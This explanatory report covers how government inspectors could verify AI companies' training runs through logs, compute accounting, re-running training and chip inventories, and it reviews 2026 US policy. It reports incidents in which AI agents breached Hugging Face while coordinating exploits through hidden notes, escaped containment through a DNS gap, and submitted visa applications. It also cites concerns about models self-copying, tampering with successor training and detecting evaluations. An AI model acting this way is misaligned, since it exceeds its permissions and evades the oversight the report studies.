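# How Intelligence and Executive-Branch Staff Could Verify What AI Companies Are Training

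## Training runs and what US officials learn about them today

Government verification of AI training means public officials checking what AI companies say about the models they are building. In the United States, a few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable models in data centres they own or rent. Federal officials know little about this work beyond what the firms tell them. The government took a much closer interest in 2026, mostly because the newest models had become good at breaking into computer systems. Government specialists now test some models before release, and a White House task force meets the companies' executives. A more intrusive idea is to place staff from the intelligence agencies or other parts of the executive branch inside the companies to confirm which models are in training.

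A company with 200,000 AI chips might tell an official that it is running three large training jobs on 160,000 of them. The official would want to know whether the three jobs are what the company says they are, and whether there is a fourth. The second question is much harder to answer, because the company may be using the other 40,000 chips to answer customers' questions or to train a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

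### What a training run is

An AI model of this kind is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training means adjusting the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the company feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, websites and computer code. The model predicts each next token, and the training program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A single pretraining run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months.

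Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a software bug. A grader, such as an automatic test or another model, scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is the same kind of calculation the chips perform when they serve customers. From the outside, a reinforcement-learning job is therefore easier to mistake for serving customers than a pretraining job is.

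Companies may also pretrain one model, start a dozen reinforcement-learning jobs from it, keep two and abandon the rest. Whether this counts as one run or thirteen is partly a matter of convention, so an official who asks for "the number of training runs" without defining the term will get a number that means little. A workable definition of a training run is one continuous job, or a linked series of jobs, that adjusts a model's weights using data or feedback.

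The size of a run is its compute, the amount of calculation it uses. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For pretraining there is a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each weight and token. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the weights takes roughly four more. A model with 500 billion weights and 33 trillion tokens of training data takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or close to 10^26 FLOP. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, N counts only the weights in use.

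Companies usually measure computing in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use or available for one hour. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its rated peak, and a large job might get 40% of that. At that rate, one chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million chip-hours. The 40,000 spare chips in the example could supply that in about ten weeks, and newer chips would take less time. An official who confirmed only the three declared jobs could therefore miss the training of a very large model.

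During a training run, the company regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. Checkpoints let engineers restart a job after a hardware failure and let researchers test the model's progress. Any checkpoint is also a working model that staff can copy, use, or train further in another run, so a model has no single creation date.

This is why use inside the company matters. Staff usually have a model well before the public does, and they use it to write code, run experiments and test other models. That period carries its own risks. In August 2026 OpenAI's security researchers described how the company's autonomous agents had come to breach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they traced the episode to early May, when agents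 were working on the evaluation of an unreleased model that the public could not have known about, let alone tested. The agents got stuck on their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time the notes grew into something like a message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

### Reporting, evaluation and verification

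Much of the confusion about government oversight of AI comes from running together three different activities.

With reporting, a company tells the government about its training runs, for example by filing a form that lists three runs under way and the size of each. Reporting is somewhat useful because it takes little effort and a false statement to the government can carry legal penalties. But an official who reads the form has only the company's word for what it is training.

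In an evaluation, testers might ask a model to find weaknesses in software or help with dangerous biology, and record how far it gets. A good evaluation can reveal a lot about the model tested. But even perfectly accurate evaluations of every product a company has released would not show whether it has other models or what it is using its chips for this week.

Verification means checking a company's statement against evidence that the company does not wholly control. If a company reports three training runs, the verifier looks for evidence that would be different if there were four. One way to get such evidence is to send an inspector, a government employee with the right to see a company's premises, records or staff to check its statements.

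Evaluators have become dissatisfied with testing only the finished model. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wrote that outside testers have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. During that time, a misaligned model (one with aims its makers did not intend) could have started an unauthorised copy of itself or tampered with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and habits, which no test of the model will reveal. A model that can tell it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo adds that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much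 earlier in development.

Apollo's remedy is the embedded evaluator, a member of a private, independent organisation who works inside the company with an employee's access. An evaluator would probably notice an undeclared run eventually. But the job is to judge whether models and safeguards are sound, and an evaluator could do that well without certifying that a list of runs is complete.

These distinctions help show what the official with the question about three jobs could learn from each of the government's arrangements since 2023.

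### The 2023 reporting duty

The reporting requirement that came closest to telling US officials what companies were training is no longer in force. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies had to describe their ongoing and planned training, how they protected it, who held the resulting weights, and how the models had performed in safety tests. Until Commerce set its own technical definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the location and capacity of each one. The threshold was a theoretical 10^20 operations a second, roughly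 100,000 H100s at the precision usual in training.

Nothing since has matched two features of that design. The reporting duty applied to the training run, whatever the company planned to do with the model, so it would have covered models meant only for internal use. It also covered planned activity, so officials could in principle learn of a run before it began. The government also asked separately about runs and clusters, which gave it two figures to compare. If a company had reported a huge cluster and only one small run, officials would have had reason to ask why.

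Biden's order required companies to report but created no inspectors to check what they filed, whatever its underlying statute, the Defense Production Act, might have allowed. The 10^26 threshold was also high for its day, since outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, at about a fifth of that. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

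President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025 (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). AGORA, a public catalogue of AI laws and policies, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. No later federal measure has restored a duty to report training runs as such.

### Testing agreements and the order of June 2026

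Evaluation survived the change of administration. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, founded under Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in 2025. (Reports from November 2026 call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI; PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also describes its staff reporting informally to the White House.) OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the centre in August 2024, and the number of companies has since risen to five. Under these agreements, the centre's scientists get access to major new models before and after release, test them, and discuss the results with the developer. The agreements are voluntary, and they do not give the centre a company's schedule of training runs or any way of knowing whether it has received everything worth examining.

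By May 2026 the White House wanted more than this. Axios reported that the West Wing and the National Security Council were negotiating with the leading companies, which were cooperating partly to avoid anything harsher. The result was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 after postponing an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final text cut the period for voluntary government review from 90 days to 30.

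The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June order as directing agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with industry on security. People sometimes call the order a system for overseeing advanced AI, which overstates its scope. Only section 3, whose text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with the government's access to models before their release.

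In that section Trump gave several agencies 60 days to do two things. The first was to build a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests, that would measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and fix the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, or NSA, the government's codebreaking and signals-intelligence service, makes that determination. The second was to design a voluntary framework, through which developers "would be able to" do the following:

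- ask the government to determine "whether model(s) under development" meet the definition of a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

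The order comes closest to giving officials a view of training in its first item, the only one that contains the phrase "under development." Under that item, the developer approaches the government, whose role is to classify. An official who has heard a rumour of a new run cannot use the clause to demand anything.

The access clause counts its 30 days back from a release. A company that plans to give a model to banks or power utilities on 1 October might give the NSA access on 1 September. If a company plans to keep the model to itself, there is no release date to count from. The test also covers only cyber skill, so a model that was extraordinary at designing pathogens or at AI research but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition. Section 3 doesn't mention runs, chips or FLOP, the quantities that would help with the question of three jobs.

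Trump added his own limit, which bars officials from reading the section as authority for any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing models. The order neither creates nor rules out a duty to report training runs or a right of inspection.

The Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are in charge of the framework. CAISI, the only federal body dedicated to testing advanced models, has no named role, although the agencies must consult its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When Axios' *AI+ Government* asked about the omission, a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer.

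### The August framework

The agencies roughly met their deadline. On 4 August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others and presented the voluntary framework, which the companies at the meeting accepted. The administration has no plans to publish it. Outsiders know about it largely from people who attended or heard about the meeting, whose accounts Nolan collected for Fortune.

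As they describe it, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national-security risk. One of her sources said nobody at the briefing clearly defined the last two terms. Models whose weights anyone can download appear to fall outside the framework. Various officials, rather than one agency, will conduct the reviews.

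Officials reportedly told the companies to submit models as near to launch-ready as possible, and not to send early checkpoints. This is reasonable in some ways, because the near-final model is the one outsiders will use, an early checkpoint may lack the finished version's safeguards, and a small team of reviewers can't examine every intermediate copy. But if companies follow the instruction, government reviewers will first see a model after its training run is over, and will lose most of the early access that the words "under development" seemed to offer in June.

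Under one provision, however, the company is to hold a model in a high-security environment while the government reviews it, with detailed logs of who uses it. Employees' access "would be limited", a phrase Nolan takes from Axios. She reads this as a possible restriction on the company's use of its own model, which she points out earlier governance proposals overlooked. If her reading is right, staff's use of the model would be somewhat restricted for up to 30 days. But the restriction would begin only when the company handed the model over, so a company that relies on its best model for its own research would have a reason to delay.

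The secrecy has drawn criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot do so if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of a de facto licensing regime. The secrecy also creates a narrower but arguably more serious problem for verification. Without a public definition of a covered model, an outsider cannot tell whether a company that submitted nothing in a given month broke its word or had nothing to submit.

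### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which explicitly mentions training. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

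*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, "during training and deployment". An internal team checks that those controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses them. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

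This design applies earlier in a model's development than the August framework and doesn't depend on a planned release. It is also a form of corporate self-government, in which the company's own staff monitor training, an auditor judges whether the controls work, and the reports go to the board. An auditor might well find a training run that no official knew about, but nothing in Mascellino's description would require the auditor to tell an official.

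The accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. According to the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he also likened it to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres other AI companies use for training, are not among the signatories.

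Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

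By October an intelligence chief was leading the government's dealings with AI companies, which makes the idea of intelligence staff inside the companies less far-fetched than it would have been a year earlier. The task force's requests so far have been more modest. Its first "action" followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By the middle of the month the group had started work with a 120-day clock and had told companies to report incidents of this sort (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A few days later, Gold (2026, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*) reported that Clayton's team was concentrating on using existing law to get companies to behave responsibly.

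Officials can learn something from incident reports about models the public has not seen, since several of the 2026 incidents happened during testing. But these reports are produced only when there is an incident, so a secret training run that goes smoothly generates none.

After meeting with the task force, the six companies committed to a timetable for the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes the timetable, which the White House published on 3 December. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is now listed in xAI's place. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to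 review compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary. As Stan points out, they set a date for hiring the auditor but none for the auditor to finish any work. None of the five items concerns an inventory of training runs, so a company could meet every deadline in January and the official from the opening example would be no closer to knowing whether there was a fourth job.

### The gap around undisclosed models

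*Under the Radar* gives the clearest statement of the problem. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the administration that former Trump officials founded in 2021, published it in the summer of 2026, after the June order and before the accord. The paper is about what it calls undisclosed models, meaning models that a company has trained and uses internally but has not announced to outsiders.

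The institute estimates that, as of early 2026, undisclosed models at the top companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones. It argues that every leading company has such models for ordinary engineering reasons. After training, staff need weeks to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on important tasks. OpenAI, for example, announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. Before release, employees use the new model themselves, increasingly for AI research, so it helps to build later models.

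The two-month figure seems best treated as a rough order of magnitude. The institute gives no derivation for it, and the o3 case suggests that the lag varies a good deal from model to model. The figure also predates most of the year's changes, and the institute expects the lag to be growing because companies now release some models first to a small group of vetted partners. Two months also understates how late an official hears about a run, because it counts only the time after training has finished.

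In a hypothetical schedule, pretraining begins on 1 January and lasts three months. Staff then use the model for two months while engineers prepare it, and the company plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 June. Under the 30-day window, the government's reviewers get access on 2 May at the earliest, four months after the run began and one month after employees started using the model. Even this timing assumes that the company volunteers the model on the first possible day.

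In the institute's view, the June order misses such models because its provision for access depends on a planned external release. The institute notes the words "under development" but considers it unclear whether they entail any government access or testing before release, and if so at what stage. The August instruction about launch-ready models has since partly settled that question, though not in the way the institute wanted. The institute's other example is the Commerce Department's export-control letter of June 2026, which named two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but no successors. Some reports said a successor to Mythos finished training later that month.

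The institute also mentions Safe Superintelligence, the company that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started. The company has never released a model, and the institute writes that the government therefore has no visibility into it. This may be the best example in the paper, because a developer that intends to go straight from research to a very powerful system, with no products along the way, would never trigger any arrangement that depends on a release.

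The institute's two most persuasive reasons for worrying about this gap are that officials may not know about a dangerous capability that thousands of company employees already know about, and that a foreign intelligence service could steal an undisclosed model and gain better tools than American defenders have. The institute also claims that over half of the researchers at top companies are foreign nationals, and that as many as half of all researchers may be unvetted Chinese nationals. It infers a substantial risk of misuse from these figures. The case for giving officials more visibility does not depend on this argument, which is weaker because nationality is a poor indicator of intent and the institute cites no case of such an employee misusing an undisclosed model.

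The institute puts forward three remedies, and would be content with any of them:

- Officials could interpret the June order's voluntary framework so that it covers undisclosed models. A company would give the government access as soon as a model matched or surpassed the best it already had, at whatever stage of development that happened.
- The president could make the same thing compulsory and require top companies to submit such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies.
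- The president could require, or invite, regular reports, perhaps monthly, on the state of a company's best undisclosed models. These might include benchmark scores, known vulnerabilities and the amount of computing power the company devotes to running them.

All three would use the classified cyber benchmarks as the trigger, so a company could not escape by slightly altering a model or saying it had no plans to release that version.

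Any of these would tell officials more than they learn today, and the monthly report would restore part of what they lost in January 2025. But the trigger depends on someone running the benchmark on a new checkpoint before anyone can know that it has crossed the threshold. If only the government holds the tests, the company must first volunteer the checkpoint. If the company also holds them, officials depend on it to run them promptly and report the result. The second remedy tries to address this by including models "likely to become covered if tested", but the developer decides which models are likely to qualify.

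The trigger also depends on capability, so officials don't learn about a half-finished run, however large, while its checkpoints are still weaker than last year's model. That matters a lot to an official who wants to know what is in training, though it hardly matters for protecting networks from a new hacking tool, since a weak checkpoint threatens nobody. The remedies add reporting and evaluation, which one version makes compulsory, but they give nobody the job of checking whether the reports are complete.

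The US government seems to have no inspectors inside AI companies to check what they are training. Press coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no case of a government employee stationed at a company for this purpose. Such an arrangement could exist in secret, since the administration has not published even its review framework, but no official or company has described one.

The outsiders who have recently entered the companies work for private organisations. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. It presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the September accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,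 promised in September. Altman had matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

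## Evidence that shows what a company is training

Suppose the company with 200,000 chips let an official in and handed over a list of its three training jobs. To check the list, the official would need to answer four questions, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out for agreements between states. For a single company they come to this:

- Are the jobs on the list what the company says they are?
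- Do the resulting models have the properties that the company claims, or that a rule requires?
- Are the declared chips doing anything that is not on the list?
- Does the company have chips that it has not declared?

A company that passes on all four could not be hiding a large training run. Baker and colleagues adapted the scheme from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear inspections. They point out that it is only about as strong as its weakest part, since anyone with something to hide will hide it where the checks are poorest. The American arrangements are lopsided because government testers examine what some finished models can do, but nobody in government seems to check the rest.

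Baker and colleagues had hostile states in mind, so much of their report concerns hardware that a foreign government could not tamper with. An American company is an easier case. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the party under inspection as a "covert adversary", which might break a rule but only if it could still appear compliant. That seems about right for a large company, which has a lot to lose from getting caught. Evidence from such a company is good enough if faking it would carry a serious chance of exposure, even if faking it is possible.

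### Checking a job against the company's records

Staff would naturally start with the log of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. For each job, the log normally records who submitted it, which chips it used, and when it started and stopped. The company already keeps this log, so requesting it creates little extra work.

Engineers can give a job any name, so a log entry that looks like a batch of tests could be a training job. The inspector has to read the code to find out. Training code contains a step that changes the model's weights, which code that only serves a model lacks. The inspector can then look at the data the job read and the checkpoints it saved. Whole-lab inspection, a proposal to give inspectors read-only access to logs, code and communications, would allow these checks.

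These records have to agree with one another, which makes a false story harder to maintain. Suppose the company says a job trained a model with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would require about 2 million chip-hours on H100-class chips running at 40% of their peak. If the scheduler shows 20 million, the model is larger than the company said, it was trained on more data, or the job did something else as well. The inspector can then ask about the gap, which may have an innocent explanation, such as a month of failed attempts under the same job name.

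Still, the company made all of these records and could edit them. To check them without relying on the company's honesty, verifiers have to test whether the recorded training could have produced the model.

### Re-running a stretch of training

Training is close to repeatable. If an engineer starts from the same checkpoint and feeds in the same data in the same order with the same settings, the result should be nearly the same weights. Shavit built a verification scheme on this fact in 2023, drawing on earlier research into "proof of learning", which is a way to show that someone really did the computation behind a model. His scheme works roughly as follows:

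1. Low-level software on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of whatever part of a model's weights is in the chip's memory.
2. The company keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their snapshots, and the company must match each snapshot to a transcript.
4. The inspectors and the company then check that retraining from the transcript would have produced the snapshot, and that no other valid transcript would have.

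Inspectors should catch a false transcript at the last step and an undisclosed run one step earlier, because the undisclosed run would leave snapshots that match no transcript. At every step, they can work with hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file, so they need not take the weights away. Shavit thought that inspecting enough chips in this way would reveal, with high probability, any large forbidden run from the past few months.

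The check takes less compute than the training, but still a substantial amount. If a run of 10^26 FLOP saves 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, each stretch between checkpoints takes 10^23 FLOP, or about 70,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips would need about three days to repeat one stretch. An inspector could do a few such tests on a company's most important runs but would have to leave most of the others untested.

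A repeated stretch of training will not exactly match the original, because chips add up long lists of numbers in varying order and each order gives slightly different rounding. Inspectors therefore have to accept a result that is close enough, and a company can cheat within that margin. Reinforcement learning is even harder to repeat, since the model's attempts involve random choices and the graders may be other programs whose behaviour has since changed. An inspector would probably have to replay the stored attempts and scores to check the changes to the weights, and then check separately that the model could plausibly have made those attempts.

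Most work since Shavit's paper tries to avoid his reliance on the chips. He acknowledged that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that it might be impossible to add those features afterwards. Baker and colleagues describe versions that use external devices, which technicians could add to existing machines. These devices are either taps on the cables between chips or sensors that measure things like power use. Their list of unsolved problems includes detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. In 2025 they judged that many of the technologies they covered had yet to be built or stress-tested.

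Rival states also need somewhere to re-run the training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call for a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they describe as "a tall order". But they stress that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. In a domestic inspection, a government engineer could choose the stretch of training to re-run, watch the company's staff load it on the company's chips, and compare the hashes. This would be much less secure against a foreign intelligence service than Shavit's design, but it could be good enough for checking a company that mainly fears getting caught.

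### Choosing which jobs to check

A big company's log for one month might list 50,000 jobs, most of them small experiments. Suppose the company has misdescribed 50 of them. If an inspector picks n jobs at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 50 is approximately:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − 50/50,000)^n

The chance of detection is about 39% for 500 jobs and about 95% for 3,000, assuming the inspector recognises every false description. If a convincing false entry gets past the inspector half the time, the chances fall to about 22% and 78%.

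One false entry can also matter more than 50, if it covers the entire training of a new model and the 50 are sloppy labels on trivial experiments. If it is the only false entry among 50,000, a random audit of 3,000 jobs has only a 6% chance of picking it.

Checking the largest jobs first works much better, because a big training run must use many chip-hours. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million. If the inspector checks every job above 10,000 chip-hours and a random sample of the smaller ones, the company would have to split its secret run into about 700 pieces to stay below the limit. Each piece would need a false entry in the log, and a random sample of 500 small jobs would include at least one of them about 99.9% of the time. Each piece would also start from a checkpoint that the previous one saved, so finding one would probably lead to the others.

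An inspector could get much the same effect by sampling chip-hours at random instead of jobs, and asking what each chip was doing in that hour. A secret run that uses 8% of the capacity has a 98% chance of appearing in at least one of 50 draws, no matter how many pieces the company splits it into. Shavit's random inspection of chips uses similar logic.

### Testing the right model

A company's accurate description of its training can still reveal that it broke a rule. Baker and colleagues give the example of a company that openly declares training data containing prohibited biological sequences. According to Shavit, inspectors could establish how much compute a training run used, what the data contained, how much of the training was reinforcement learning, and how well the resulting model does on chosen tests.

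The code, the data and the model itself show what a company is training, and the government already has some experience with this evidence through CAISI's testing. The remaining difficulty is confirming that the tested model is the one the run produced, since a company could submit a weaker or better-behaved version. An inspector can check this by hashing the checkpoint when the run saves it and comparing the result with the hash of the model the testers receive, because changing even one weight would change the hash.

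Companies may worry that testers will see too much. Confidential Computing, a feature of some newer AI chips, partly addresses this concern by letting two parties load encrypted material into a chip that runs only a program both have approved. The British government's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

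An inspector cannot determine a model's purpose from its weights or from the building that houses it. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. An inspector who is allowed to count chips but not read code could therefore confirm that a large training run exists, but would learn very little about its purpose.

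### Accounting for every chip-hour

To answer the official's harder question, whether there is a fourth job, Baker and colleagues recommend compute accounting. Verifiers add up all the computation the declared chips could have done, subtract what the company can explain, and check whether the remainder is big enough to matter. Baker and colleagues prefer this to accounting for electricity, which has many other uses, or for algorithms and data, which are easy to hide because they take up so little space.

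Here is an account for an invented company with 100,000 chips, each running at 40% of its peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. Real companies have several kinds of chip with different speeds.

| Item, for 30 days | Chip-hours | Possible FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the chips could do | 72 million | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| Explained by records (92%) | 66.2 million | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Unexplained (8%) | 5.8 million | 8.3 × 10^24 |

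The unexplained hours are equivalent to 8,000 chips working all month. If the gap stayed the same size for a year, those chips could perform about 10^26 FLOP.

The unexplained hours are enough to matter under current law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, which those hours could supply in 36 days. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which would take about a year. But California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so a company could use the hours to push an existing model over the threshold. A model already at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP would need about 18 days. One month of the unexplained hours could also supply more than 80 training runs at the 10^23 FLOP threshold that President Biden's defunct order set for biological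 models.

All of these figures are upper limits. They assume that every unexplained hour went to training, and an 8% gap would more likely have several innocent causes:

- chips broke down, or engineers took them offline for maintenance;
- chips sat idle while a large job waited for enough of them to come free;
- a job crashed, and the hours since its last checkpoint went into work it had to repeat;
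- new chips arrived in the middle of the month, but the inventory counted them from the first day;
- a team ran quick tests outside the scheduler, or the logging software failed.

An inspector can probably learn more from the pattern of the gap than from its size. Breakdowns produce thousands of short gaps on different machines. A pretraining run would look like, for example, four weeks of unexplained time on the same 8,000 neighbouring chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because chips that only generate attempts at tasks don't need to be close together or synchronized, so a company could scatter them more widely.

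Electricity use helps to test the innocent explanations. An H100 draws up to 700 watts when busy and a small fraction of that when idle. If the 8,000 chips had been idle, the power company's meter, which the AI company doesn't control, should have shown demand roughly 5 megawatts lower than if they had all been working. But answering customers' questions also keeps chips busy, so the meter can't show that a busy chip was training. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell training from other work by power use alone if someone were trying to disguise it. It could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, since they could then record the power use of known jobs for comparison.

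Network traffic is better for that purpose. In pretraining, thousands of chips must exchange their proposed changes to the weights at every step. Serving a model needs fast links only within small groups of chips, with little more than text going in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to physically limit training. Technicians would join, say, 128 chips with fast links but give the group such a slow connection to the outside that it could answer questions but not take part efficiently in a large training run. In a reinforcement-learning job, most of the traffic resembles that of serving, but the chips that attempt the tasks must regularly receive updated weights, and an inspector could look for those transfers.

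A less obvious way to hide training is to understate utilisation, so that the declared run seems to account for more chip-hours than it used. Suppose the company declares one run of 10^26 FLOP for the month and says its chips achieved 40% of their peak. That run would take 69 million chip-hours, almost all of those available. If the chips actually achieved 50%, the run took only 56 million. The other 14 million chip-hours could hold another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as the 8% gap, and the records would appear complete. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an open research problem. Re-running part of the declared job helps here too, because the inspector can time it.

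### Chips the company has not declared

Even a perfect account of the declared chips doesn't cover undeclared ones, so the inspector also needs an inventory that someone other than the company can confirm. The supplier knows how many chips it sold, the company's accounts show how many it paid for, and an inspector can count how many are in the building. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer can spread a run over several sites and partly because few companies make the chips. They note that physical counts, with cameras to confirm that the chips stay in place, could start immediately.

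When an AI company trains in another firm's data centre, that firm has its own record of the chip-hours it billed, which the AI company cannot edit. An inspector could compare the two companies' figures without reading any code. Google mostly uses chips of its own design in its own data centres, so outside evidence would have to come from the chip manufacturers. In either case, an inventory covers only the sites and contracts that inspectors find out about, and smaller stocks of chips matter more as compute needs fall.

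For all four questions, people may be a quicker source of evidence than machines. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies the methods most ready to use, because they require no new technology. They are much less sure how well these methods work, since that depends on how many employees know about a secret training run and how loyal or good at lying those employees are.

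### Showing that training has stopped

The hardest thing for a company to prove is that it is not training something. An official can confirm that a run exists by looking at it, but confirming that none exists requires a full account of what every chip is being used for. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced two pauses in 2026 that show how difficult this would be in practice.

The first followed the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on "our latest models intended for deployment". The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told Axios earlier that month that it was pausing some work.

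Smaller training jobs and evaluations continued during the two-week pause. As described, the pause also did not cover reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI did not plan to release, or any pretraining. Yet the model mainly responsible for the July breach was an internal research model with no planned release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI restricted such models separately. Immediately after the breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and it later let jobs resume one at a time. An inspector could therefore have found thousands of chips in use and several training jobs running while OpenAI was still keeping its commitment.

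The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI also said it would start a new run rather than resume the one in which this happened. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, notes that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. Electricity use would therefore not have fallen close to zero.

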